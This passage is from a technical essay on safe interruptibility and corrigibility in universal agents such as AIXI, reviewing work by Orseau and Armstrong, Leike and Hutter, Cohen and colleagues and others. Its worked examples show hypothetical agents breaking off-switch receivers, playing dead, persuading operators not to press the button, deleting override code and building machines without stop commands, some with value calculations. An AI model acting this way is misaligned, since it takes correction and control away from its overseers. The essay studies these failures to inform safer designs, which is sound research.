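If the history records the executed actions, AIXI seems close to what Orseau and Armstrong want. But they call it "not a good candidate" for safe interruptibility because it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal unless it explores more.

AIXI's failure to be safely interruptible follows directly from the definition, although the paper doesn't spell this out. A safely interruptible base policy must meet the condition for every initiation function, including the one that always returns 0. With that function the agent is never interrupted, and the condition reduces to ordinary asymptotic optimality. An agent that doesn't learn to act optimally when left alone therefore can't be safely interruptible.

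Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter report that his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and that its main idea is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

An example of my own shows how this can happen. An agent earns 0.5 per step from a routine job, with a discount factor of 0.99. It thinks a machine next to it might start working at some unknown step. Once the machine works, holding its lever down for five steps earns nothing during those steps but unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent gives weight ½ to the machine never working and divides the other ½ among the possible starting steps, with weight 1/(2n(n + 1)) for step n.

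If the agent assigns probability p to the lever unlocking the reward, holding it down has a value of at most 0.99^5 × (0.5 + 0.5p). This exceeds 0.5 only if p is above about 0.052. Each failed attempt rules out all start dates up to that point. After a failed attempt that begins at step s, the later dates have a total probability of 1/(s + 2). If s is 18 or more, this is at most 0.05, which is too low for the agent to try again. The agent learns nothing about the machine from routine work, so the probability doesn't change and it never makes another attempt.

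If the machine starts working at step 1,000, the best policy from then on is worth about 0.95 and the agent's is worth 0.5. The gap of 0.45 recurs at every step, so the average gap doesn't go to zero. The agent calculated correctly, because given its prior, another attempt had a lower expected value than the routine job.

### A prior that prevents exploration

In the example, the agent explores for a while and then stops. Leike and Hutter construct priors under which AIXI may never explore. They call one the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI keep to an arbitrary policy by leading it to expect a bad outcome if it deviates.

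They begin with any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε above zero. Then they define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time it takes a different action, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight.

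While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no observation shifts weight between them. After rescaling, ν always has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). Following π has the same value in both. Deviating has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore takes π's action whenever the expected value of following π is above ε.

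In the warehouse, let π be "always sort boxes" and ε be 0.01. Sorting is worth 0.4, and any other action is worth less than 0.01 because AIXI is about 99% sure that it leads to hell. AIXI therefore sorts boxes forever, even if fetching would give more reward. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value from the start is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment.

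Leike and Hutter construct a second prior for agents that care only about a fixed number of steps. Its programs scramble the agent's actions so that all actions lead to the same predicted percepts. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. They concede that this prior is unnatural, because none of its programs is shorter than the agent's lifetime. Ordinary sequence prediction is less sensitive to the choice of universal prior, because changing the programming language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. No such guarantee exists for AIXI's rewards.

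An override can free AIXI from the dogmatic prior, though Leike and Hutter don't consider this case. Suppose the operators make the robot fetch a box, and it receives a reward of 1. If the history records the executed actions, it contains a deviation from π without the punishment that ν predicted. The weight of ν falls to zero, and AIXI continues with the ordinary mixture ξ. If the history records the intended actions, it shows only that the robot kept sorting boxes and received some unusual percepts. The weight of ν doesn't change, and AIXI continues to sort.

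### Failing the definition without resisting interruption

AIXI can fail to explore without resisting interruption, as the dogmatic prior shows. Let π be "always sort boxes and never touch the off switch". With ε = 0.01, AIXI sorts boxes and leaves the switch alone. In a warehouse where fetching averages 0.5 per step, it loses 0.1 at every step, so it is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. However, it does nothing to prevent an interruption.

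AIXI might even accept a permanent shutdown. If it expects to run for only one more step, following π is worth 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. This is below ε = 0.01, so the theorem no longer guarantees that AIXI follows π. With ε = 0.001 the guarantee still holds, and AIXI spends its last step sorting.

Leike and Hutter's theorem also applies to a policy that first disables the switch and then sorts boxes. With that policy and a small enough ε, AIXI disables the switch because it expects hell if it doesn't. This agent and the one that leaves its switch alone both fail the definition because they miss the same better job, so failing it doesn't show whether an agent disables its switch.

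## Can a universal agent be proved safely interruptible?

AIXI itself isn't safely interruptible, because it may stop exploring too early. But Orseau and Armstrong prove that another universal agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment. They start from Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent and make it explore more often, so that interruptions can't keep it from learning. This exploration is dangerous, however, because an agent that explores enough to satisfy the definition in every computable environment will eventually try actions that may destroy it.

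### An agent that never stops exploring

Lattimore and Hutter's agent uses a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. It takes the first environment on the list that fits its whole history and follows the best policy for that environment. A single wrong prediction permanently rules out an environment. Unlike AIXI, the agent doesn't average over its candidates, though Lattimore and Hutter think the two agents would probably be quite similar if the list put simpler environments first.

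This rule alone could leave the agent with a wrong model whose errors it never observes. For example, the warehouse robot earns 0.4 per step by sorting boxes and could average 0.5 by fetching them. If the first environment on its list predicts no reward for carrying a box, the robot sorts boxes, receives exactly the reward that this environment predicts, and never moves on to the true environment.

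The agent therefore also explores. At step t it starts an exploration with probability 1/t, then picks random actions for log t steps. (All logarithms here are natural.) In the first million steps this happens about 14 times, and an exploration that starts at step one million lasts about 14 steps. Explorations have to get longer because some errors show only after many consecutive actions. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if its discount factor is constant. They believe AIXI would also have this property if it explored in a similar way.

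### Making room for the override

If someone presses the button whenever the robot is outside, the robot can learn what carrying a box earns only if the override fails during an exploration. Exposing a more complicated error may take m steps in a row without an override. If the override fails with probability 1/log t at each step, the chance that such an exploration starts at step t is roughly

(1/t) × (1/log t)^m.

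For m of 2 or more, these chances have a finite sum over all time, so the agent might never complete the exploration it needs. With the original exploration rate, the override would have to fail more often, with probability 1/log log t. Orseau and Armstrong think θ, the reliability of the override, would then rise too slowly.

They change the agent in two ways. First, the agent starts explorations with probability √(t + 1) − √t, or about 1/(2√t), which allows θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

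| Probability of starting an exploration | Explorations in the first million steps | θ at step one million | θ at step one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t (original) | about 14 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| about 1/(2√t) (modified) | about 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Under the original rate, θ would reach 0.93 only at a step whose number has more than 434,000 digits. The modified schedule is much faster, but θ still doesn't reach 0.99 until about step 10^43.

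The other change is that the agent keeps the same policy between explorations. When an exploration ends, the agent picks the first environment that fits its history and follows the best policy for that environment until the next exploration. It does this even if it observes something that contradicts the environment. Around step one million, explorations start about 2,000 steps apart on average, so the agent may act on a refuted model for that long. Orseau and Armstrong make this change only to simplify the proof and expect the theorem to hold without it.

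### Two sources of loss

By Theorem 18, the modified agent with this schedule for θ is weakly safely interruptible in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The average gap between the optimal policy's value and the base policy's value therefore goes to zero. The same schedule works for every initiation function and interruption policy.

The proof begins with the agent's choice of model. The agent only ever moves further along its list, and it can't move past the true environment, because no observation contradicts that one. So after finitely many changes it settles on a final model, which need not be the true environment. The gap at each step then has two parts:

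The difference in value between the optimal policy and the agent's own policy is the sum of two parts: the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the final model's best policy, and the value of the final model's best policy minus the value of the agent's own policy.

The first part is the loss from having a wrong model, and the second is the loss from exploring. The proof shows that each averages out to zero.

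The loss from exploring is easier to bound. Once the agent has settled on its final model, it follows that model's best policy except when it explores. Orseau and Armstrong use an approximation lemma: if two policies produce the same history for long enough, their values are nearly equal, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, agreement over 459 steps keeps the values within 0.01 of each other. The agent can therefore lose more than 0.01 only during an exploration or in the 459 steps before one. About √t explorations start in the first t steps, so the number of affected steps is at most about

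(459 + log t) × √t.

The share of steps spent exploring goes to zero. The bound on this share is 47% after a million steps and 0.05% after a trillion. With the original exploration rate, it would be only 0.7% after a million steps, so the more reliable override requires more time spent exploring. Orseau and Armstrong don't give these figures, but they follow from the two rates.

### How the agent gets rid of a wrong model

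The proof uses a separation lemma to bound the loss from a wrong model. Suppose a model fits the history so far, but the value of its best policy is more than ε below that of the truly optimal policy. Then following one of these two policies will contradict the model within a fixed number of steps.

In one of the lemma's two cases, the model overestimates the value of its own best policy by more than ε/2. The agent can then follow that policy and will see the model's predictions fail, because by the approximation lemma a difference in value that large must show up in the history within a fixed number of steps.

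If the model doesn't overestimate its own best policy by that much, it must underestimate the truly optimal one. The optimal policy's true value is more than ε above the true value of the model's best policy, and therefore more than ε/2 above the value the model predicts for its best policy. The model predicts no higher value for any other policy, so its prediction for the optimal policy is too low by more than ε/2, and following the optimal policy will contradict it.

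The sorting robot is an example of the second case. Its model is right about sorting and wrong about carrying, so only carrying a box can expose the error. If the model had predicted a reward of 0.9 for sorting, the robot would have found the error by sorting.

Now suppose that the average loss from the final model did not go to zero. Then the loss would exceed some fixed ε on a lasting share of all steps. At each of those steps, m correct actions would expose the model, for some fixed number m. An exploration does this if three things happen:

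- it starts at that step, with probability about 1/(2√t);
- the override doesn't act for m steps, with probability at least (1/log t)^m;
- the m random actions are all the right ones, with probability 1/A^m if there are A actions to choose from.

Any fixed power of 1/log t is eventually larger than 1/t^¼, so the product of the three probabilities is eventually larger than a constant times 1/t^¾. The sum of this product over a lasting share of all steps grows without limit. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which is also used in the proof for Q-learning, infinitely many such explorations occur. But even one would rule out the final model, which the agent by assumption never drops. This contradiction shows that the average loss must go to zero.

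In the warehouse, the robot only has to carry one box to rule out the wrong environment. It then fetches boxes, however often the override sends it back inside.

### How long the agent may take

The theorem gives no rate of learning, and learning can take extremely long. Suppose that exposing a wrong model takes seven particular actions in a row, the agent has two actions available, and someone presses the button at every step. Explorations are shorter than seven steps until about step 1,100. Without interruptions, the expected number of explorations that begin with those seven actions would reach one at about step 26,000.

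With interruptions, the override also has to fail seven times in a row. At step one million, the chance of this is about one in 100 million. The expected number of successful explorations, counted in the same way, does not reach one until about step 10^30. These figures follow from the schedules if the interruption policy never takes the right actions itself.

Interruptions cause delay, but so do short explorations. If an error takes 459 steps to show, explorations are too short to reveal it until about step 10^199, even without interruptions.

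### Limits of the theorem

Because the guarantee is only an average over time, the agent may miss rare opportunities forever. Suppose a valuable opportunity comes up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole lifetime, the modified agent is expected to be exploring at only about three of those steps. Even if it never discovers the opportunity, the average gap still goes to zero because steps near an opportunity become so rare.

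The restriction to deterministic environments matters more for real applications. The proof relies on being able to rule out a model with a single observation. If rain is truly random, no single observation contradicts a model that gives rain a 50% chance, so picking the first environment that fits the history no longer identifies a good model. The theorem still covers weather that looks random but follows a computable deterministic rule.

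Nobody can run the agent either, because no algorithm can find the first computable environment that fits a given history. Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. For any such policy, they define an environment that gives a reward of 0 when the agent takes the action the policy would choose, and 1 when it takes any other. This environment is computable because the policy is, and in it the policy always gets 0 while the optimal policy always gets 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends this result to policies that randomise. A safely interruptible policy has to be asymptotically optimal even if nobody interrupts it, so no computable policy can be safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments. For smaller classes, such as many of those with finitely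 many states, Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm is computable if it has access to random numbers.

Whether an agent can be safely interruptible also depends on how it discounts future rewards. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of a discount function under which the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. They prove that, with this function, no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Therefore, no agent with this discounting can be safely interruptible in that class.

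### Thompson sampling and Inq

Other universal agents do learn in environments that involve chance. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. Their result holds for every countable class of environments, so it covers the class of all computable environments.

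They also show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent keeps testing whether a path to a better reward has opened, and it loses a fixed amount of value with each test. They don't settle whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later describe it as weakly optimal.

Cohen and colleagues call their strongly optimal agent Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq considers explorations of every length and is more likely to follow one the more it expects to learn from it. It measures learning by how much its posterior weights would change. Because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, Inq explores less and less.

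Neither paper proves that its agent is safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover these agents. It therefore appears to be an open question whether Theorem 18 extends to stochastic environments.

The existing proof for Thompson sampling does not carry over directly. It requires a fixed minimum chance that the agent follows each important candidate's best policy throughout its planning horizon. If someone presses the button at every step, the agent can do this only if the override fails many times in a row, and the chance of that goes to zero as θ approaches 1.

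Inq looks more promising, because a blocked exploration teaches it nothing and so remains just as attractive. Suppose that, on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero, Inq still expected to learn a substantial amount from an exploration of m steps. Even if the override failed only with probability 1/log t, Inq would still complete infinitely many of these explorations, by the same kind of sum as in Theorem 18. It would then learn an infinite amount, which is impossible under its prior. Such steps must therefore become rare, which suggests that Inq might be safely interruptible in the weak sense. This is only a sketch, and a proof would also have to show that the base policy performs nearly optimally once engineers disconnect the override.

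### The danger of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for falling into a trap. Leike and colleagues point out that it even requires the agent to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalise this observation as a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

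Suppose a robot keeps passing a red lever, which it has pulled three times without reward. A second environment is identical except that the fourth pull brings a reward of 1 at every later step. This environment is computable, so an asymptotically optimal robot must also do well there. If the robot never pulls the lever again, it has the same experience in both environments, but in the second its value stays well below 1, while a single pull would raise it to nearly 1. The robot must therefore pull the lever a fourth time. By the same argument, it must pull a fifth time, a sixth and so on. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to action sequences of any length.

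If each pull has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The argument assumes that no policy in the true environment has a value approaching 1, because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has no reason to look for more. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without this assumption.

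Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction, so the event could be the agent disabling its own off switch. With probability one, a strongly optimal agent either causes the event or eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. A weakly optimal agent may keep having such opportunities, but not on a lasting share of steps. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many of its abilities to reach that state.

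The danger can arise quickly for Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the modified exploration rate. Suppose the agent has two actions and is always five particular actions away from falling off a cliff. If nobody interrupts it, the expected number of explorations that begin with those five actions reaches one at about step 2,000.

The override delays the fall, but Orseau and Armstrong's proof implies that the override can't prevent it. For the agent to rule out every wrong model, any sequence of actions, including the one that leads over the cliff, must eventually be carried out despite the override, provided the agent has the chance to try it on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. If someone presses the button at every step, and the interruption policy always moves the agent away from the edge, the expected number of explorations that lead over the cliff reaches one only at about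 step 10^19. This is very good protection in practice, but the theorem covers only the limit, where the agent falls with probability one.

### Would a Bayes-optimal agent be better?

AIXI can avoid this outcome because it stops exploring when the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given their theorem. One might conclude that designers should give up asymptotic optimality and build agents that maximise expected reward under their prior.

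But the prior then determines which risks the agent takes. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. It believes that if it pulls a lever, it will earn nothing at that step and then either receive a reward of 1 per step forever, with probability p, or be destroyed. Pulling the lever has a normalised value of 0.99p, so the robot pulls it if p is above about 0.505. A robot with p = 0.6 therefore accepts a 40% chance of destruction, while one with p = 0.4 never pulls the lever. Both are Bayes-optimal, and either could be badly wrong about the lever. As Ebtekar and Cohen put it, whether AIXI avoids traps or steers into them depends on its prior. For almost any policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it, so Bayes-optimality alone guarantees very little about safety.

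Designers could also restrict the class of environments the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. People don't seriously consider that the next pull of a useless lever will bring them permanent bliss, and an agent that excluded such possibilities would have less reason to keep exploring. But excluding far-fetched hypotheses doesn't resolve realistic uncertainty about an unfamiliar action. Unless a trusted mentor can explore for it, the agent must still either try the action and risk disaster or avoid it and perhaps miss something valuable.

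Choosing Bayes-optimality also means giving up safe interruptibility as Orseau and Armstrong define it. An agent that sensibly leaves a dangerous lever alone fails their definition if pulling the lever would in fact have earned more reward.

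## Would a safely interruptible agent leave its off switch alone?

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem supports the claim that their safely interruptible universal agent has no reason to give up reward to avoid an override. The agent may still break the switch for other reasons, and it may resist a shutdown that works in another way, such as a power cut. Orseau and Armstrong make a broader claim when they write that the agent, because it is safely interruptible, "will not try to prevent a human operator" from repeatedly overriding it. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its expected reward.

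### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Theorem 18 shows that interruptions leave no lasting bias, in the sense that the base policy's average performance over time approaches that of π*, the best policy without overrides. The theorem doesn't cover off switches, so we have to work out what π* would do with one.

Suppose the button in the earlier example triggers an override instead of a permanent shutdown. π* plans as though it will choose all its own future actions, so disabling the button would lose it a step of reward and gain it nothing. A base policy that approaches π* can therefore disable the button only on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, though the agent's random exploration may still disable it by accident. An agent that counts overrides as part of its task would give up that reward to disable the button if overrides were frequent enough, so the theorem removes one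 motive for resistance.

This conclusion assumes that the override works. The agent's actions cannot change the initiation function I or the reliability θ, but I depends on the history, which the actions do change. If the operators send their signal by radio, a robot that breaks the receiver keeps the signal out of its history, so the override never starts.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator "has designed a correct reward function for the task". The agent then needs interrupting only because it hasn't finished learning. With a wrong reward function, more learning can make things worse. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every box it carries in, and discovers that it can earn more by carrying the same box out and in again. The operators can stop it each time, but the robot returns to its base policy, and so to the trick, as soon as they release it. The theorem's guarantee is a drawback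 here, because it means that interruptions won't train the robot out of the habit.

The best reply is that an interruption gives the operators time to correct the reward function, but the theorem doesn't cover that correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes it the central problem. In that paper, the programmers have only a first attempt at specifying their goals and don't trust it, and an agent that pursues this attempt has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change it.

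### A switch that gets in the way

An agent that plans as though nobody will override it has no reason to preserve the equipment that makes overrides possible. Suppose the receiver for the operators' remote control stands in the warehouse doorway. The robot can drive straight through, breaking the receiver, and fetch a box every two steps, or drive around it and fetch a box every three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving through is worth about 0.50 and driving around about 0.33.

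A robot that always drives around the receiver falls short of π* by about 0.17 at every step, so it isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. In this warehouse, a robot can satisfy the definition only if it eventually drives through the receiver. Orseau and Armstrong don't discuss such a case, but this result follows from their definition.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) classify interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, a method that adjusts an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing a shutdown instruction. They note that utility-indifferent agents may have no incentive to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or to make sure they receive the correct instruction.

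One answer is that a correct reward function would count the broken receiver as damage. In the example, withholding all reward for 41 steps, starting when the receiver breaks, would be enough. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties, because an agent with a motive to deceive its programmers will search for a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. Their criticism has less force here, because the robot gains nothing from being free of overrides, and breaking the receiver only saves it a step per trip. A modest penalty therefore works, and so does moving the receiver out of the doorway. But the designers still have to think of everything the override depends on, including the batteries in the remote control.

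### Interruptions the agent could foresee

Yudkowsky objects that interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it can't help with an agent that foresees one. I think this goes too far for overrides, because π* leaves future overrides out of its plans whether or not its history contains signs of them, and the universal agent follows the best policy for a model environment that contains no overrides. The objection does apply to other events around an interruption, such as the long inspections at the warehouse door, which the agent can predict and try to avoid.

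Ignoring overrides causes a different problem when they are scheduled, a case that Orseau and Armstrong leave open. Consider a crane that earns a reward of 1 for each load it lifts onto a roof. A lift takes three steps, and every night at 2 a.m. an override stops all movement for an hour. If a load is in the air at that moment, it swings in the wind and falls. One step before the break, the crane still starts a new lift, because it plans as if the lift will earn 1 in three steps and waiting would only delay the reward.

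A hundred dropped loads don't change the crane's plan. Each time, the history records the action "stop" followed by a falling load, so the crane learns that stopping in mid-lift is a bad idea, which it already planned not to do.

The designers can do the preparation themselves. The interruption policy can be any policy, so they could start the interruption at 1:50 and have the policy lower the load before it stops the crane. This works because the designers know how to put down a load, but it works less well for an agent whose projects they don't understand. Carey and Everitt describe a more general approach, causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for all possible instructions but doesn't try to influence which one it receives.

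### Permanent shutdown

The definition of safe interruptibility describes behaviour as the number of steps grows without limit, so it does not cover a permanent shutdown, which ends the steps. Shutdown could be modelled as an endless interruption during which the interruption policy keeps the agent still, but the override must sometimes fail so that the agent can keep learning. On the schedule in Theorem 18, it fails about 7% of the time at step one million, so an agent "shut down" then would choose its own actions about 72 times in the next thousand steps.

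Alternatively, shutdown can be an event in the environment, such as someone pulling out the plug. π* then takes shutdown into account and secures the plug whenever the risk is high enough, just as it would disable a button that shuts it down for good. π* is still safely interruptible in a known environment by Theorem 7, so the same agent can be safely interruptible and ignore its override button while guarding its plug.

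An agent that lets someone unplug it also satisfies the definition, because every policy has value 0 once the agent is off, so the gap stays at zero. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish this agent from one that guards its plug.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that Orseau and Armstrong's framework contains forced actions but no shutdown state. They think this difference matters during training but not once the agent's policy is finished, because people can then treat an override as the end of the run, decide what to do, and start a new run later. This is a fair defence of the method as a training technique, since the designers could let the agent learn with an imperfect override, then freeze its policy and make the override certain. However, the frozen policy would still try to stop people from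 unplugging the agent if it had learned that doing so increases its reward.

### Playing dead

Ebtekar and Cohen raise a subtler objection. Suppose an agent maximises reward on the assumption that its shutdown signal will never be on. It acts as if the button does nothing, so it has no direct reason to care about the button. But it may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap it if it kept moving after they pressed it. It then has reason to "play dead" when they press the button. Because it earns less reward while playing dead, it may also try to persuade the operators not to press the button, or seek enough power that it no longer has to worry about them.

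They give no numbers, but the argument is easy to put into figures. A robot earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.99. At the next step, the operators will press the button. They will then watch the robot for ten steps and scrap it if it moves. The robot believes that it will go on choosing its own actions, so it compares these plans:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Keep working after the press | 0.005 |
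| Play dead for ten steps, then return to work | 0.452 |
| Spend five steps persuading the operators not to press | 0.475 if it succeeds |

If a failed attempt at persuasion only delays the press, persuasion is the best plan when its chance of success is above about 49%. A robot that expected many presses would accept lower odds.

The robot rarely gets to carry out its plan to play dead, because the override stops it. But the persuasion happens before anyone presses the button, while the base policy is still in control.

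Orseau and Armstrong's agent can learn from its own experience how its operators respond to disobedience only if it survives their response. If they scrap a disobedient robot, that robot learns nothing, though it might see them scrap another one. If they instead take it to a workshop for 200 steps, it can learn this directly. Under the definition, the override sometimes fails, so the robot sometimes keeps moving after a press and observes what the operators do. In the workshop version, continuing to work after a press is worth about 0.07, still far less than playing dead.

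The operators' response is part of the environment, so π* also takes it into account. If presses are regular and persuasion is reliable, the gap for a robot that never tries persuasion doesn't average out to zero, so that robot fails the definition, while one that manipulates its operators passes.

The incentive in this example comes from the punishment, so the operators could remove it by not punishing the robot. When the override fails, they could keep pressing the off switch until it works. This takes some discipline, because people who see a robot ignore its off switch will want to take it apart.

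Gunter and colleagues use "playing dead" in a related sense, for a policy that goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in tests would also do so in a slightly different environment. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't play dead. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down. For example, the real building might have a standby mode that the test building lacked.

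### What else should a correctable agent do?

MIRI described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues require considerably more of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

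Carey and Everitt turn part of this list into a definition called shutdown instructability, with three conditions. The agent must be obedient, so it always shuts down when asked. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever stopping the agent is better than letting it continue, given what the human knows. It must also be cautious, so that stopping it never has a negative expected value for the human. Without this last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

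Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does the human no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and the obedient agent stops. In every other case, the result is at least as good as stopping. The expected result is therefore at least as good as that of always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping has a non-negative expected result.

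Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose, using invented figures, that it benefits half its users by 2 and harms the other half by 4, and that stopping it gives 0. If nobody stops it, the average is −1. If the harmed users notice and stop it, the average is +1. If the chatbot always stopped when asked but talked the harmed users out of asking, the average would be −1 again, so obedience alone isn't enough to prevent harm.

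*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) proposes a narrower set of demands. Thorstad starts from a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He replaces the button with any shutdown request and limits the demands to specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage one. His version of the problem doesn't cover deception, repair or the preservation of safety measures.

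The table compares these demands with what safe interruptibility provides. The last column follows from the definition and the examples above.

| Demand | Made by | Does safe interruptibility provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down on request | Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt, Thorstad | Partly: the override can still fail while the agent learns |
| Don't try to prevent the request | Soares and colleagues, Thorstad | Partly: the agent doesn't resist forced actions as such, but may resist their side effects |
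| Don't manipulate or deceive | Soares and colleagues | No |
| Make sure the human asks when necessary | Carey and Everitt | No |
| Be safe to stop at any time | Carey and Everitt | No: the crane starts its lift |
| Repair or report a broken switch | Soares and colleagues | No |
| Keep successors correctable | Soares and colleagues | No |
| Otherwise pursue goals competently | Soares and colleagues, Thorstad | Yes, in the long run |

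The theorem succeeds most clearly on the last row, which is useful to anyone supervising a learning robot. It helps much less with the other rows, even on Thorstad's shorter list.

Carey and Everitt's definition has gaps too. An agent that satisfied it could still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Whether an agent meets the definition also depends on the particular human, because one person may spot a problem that another would miss.

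### Rewriting the override

So far, the agent could affect the override only through the equipment that carries the signal. But an override is also code, which the agent's actions may be able to affect directly.

Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-seeking agent would protect its code, but they considered only one replacement, a program that earned nothing. An agent that could remove only the override from its code would face a different choice.

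Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model that choice in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They note that their model resembles earlier ones by Orseau and Ring. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy it will follow from the next step on. Its choice depends on how it predicts its own future. A realistic agent predicts that the new policy will select its actions, while an ignorant agent predicts that its present policy will keep selecting them, whichever new policy it chooses.

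"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a realistic agent that judges the future by its current goals will leave its policy essentially unchanged. An ignorant agent may rewrite itself, even for the worse, because it doesn't anticipate the effects. A third kind of agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to the maximum. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old setting.

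The result about realistic agents doesn't show that they will keep an override. Such an agent keeps its policy because that policy is the best by its current goals, and a policy with an override usually isn't. In the warehouse example, fetching boxes earns 0.5 per step without overrides and 0.25 with them, while sorting earns 0.4. A realistic agent that includes the override in its forecast can earn 0.4 by sorting, but it can expect about 0.49 if it spends one step deleting the override, so it deletes the override.

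A safely interruptible agent is ignorant about the override, though it may be realistic about everything else. It expects to earn 0.5 per step with or without the override code, so it has no reason to spend a step deleting the code, but also no reason to keep it. This is Yudkowsky's other objection, that an advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code wouldn't want the code to go on existing. A very small advantage can then lead the agent to remove the code. If the agent rewrites its program to run faster and the version without the override is slightly shorter, it chooses that version.

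Designers could lower the agent's utility whenever it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues call this an easy way to prevent dangerous changes but prefer to avoid it, because some changes are useful and it may be hard to allow only those. Protecting an override is a more limited task, since designers need to forbid changes to only one component. A small penalty should be enough for an agent that gains almost nothing from deleting the override, provided the penalty applies to every way of getting around it.

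### Building something without an off switch

An agent can leave its own code untouched and still build a machine that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It could design the machinery to halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. They prove that a utility-indifferent agent will not give up any utility, however little, to do this, no matter how bad the result would be if the machinery kept running.

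The same problem arises for a safely interruptible agent. Suppose such a robot can write a controller for a forklift in five steps, or in six if it includes a stop command. The robot earns nothing while it writes, and both versions bring in the same reward afterwards. The extra step delays that reward, which lowers the value of the safer version by 1%, so the robot leaves the stop command out. When the operators later override the robot, the forklift keeps running because its controller has no stop command.

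An agent that counted overrides as part of its task would have a stronger motive to build the forklift, since it might then keep receiving reward while the operators held it still. Safe interruptibility removes that motive, and with it the worst form of the problem, but building the forklift would still save the agent one step.

Carey and Everitt's definition rules out the unstoppable forklift, because an agent counts as shut down only when all the subagents it created have shut down too. Enforcing this through an override is harder. The interruption policy can make the robot send the forklift a stop command, but the command will have no effect if the forklift's software doesn't accept it. Ebtekar and Cohen identify the same weakness in their own design, where a trusted mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop its successor.

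## Can a reward correction make AIXI indifferent to its shutdown button?

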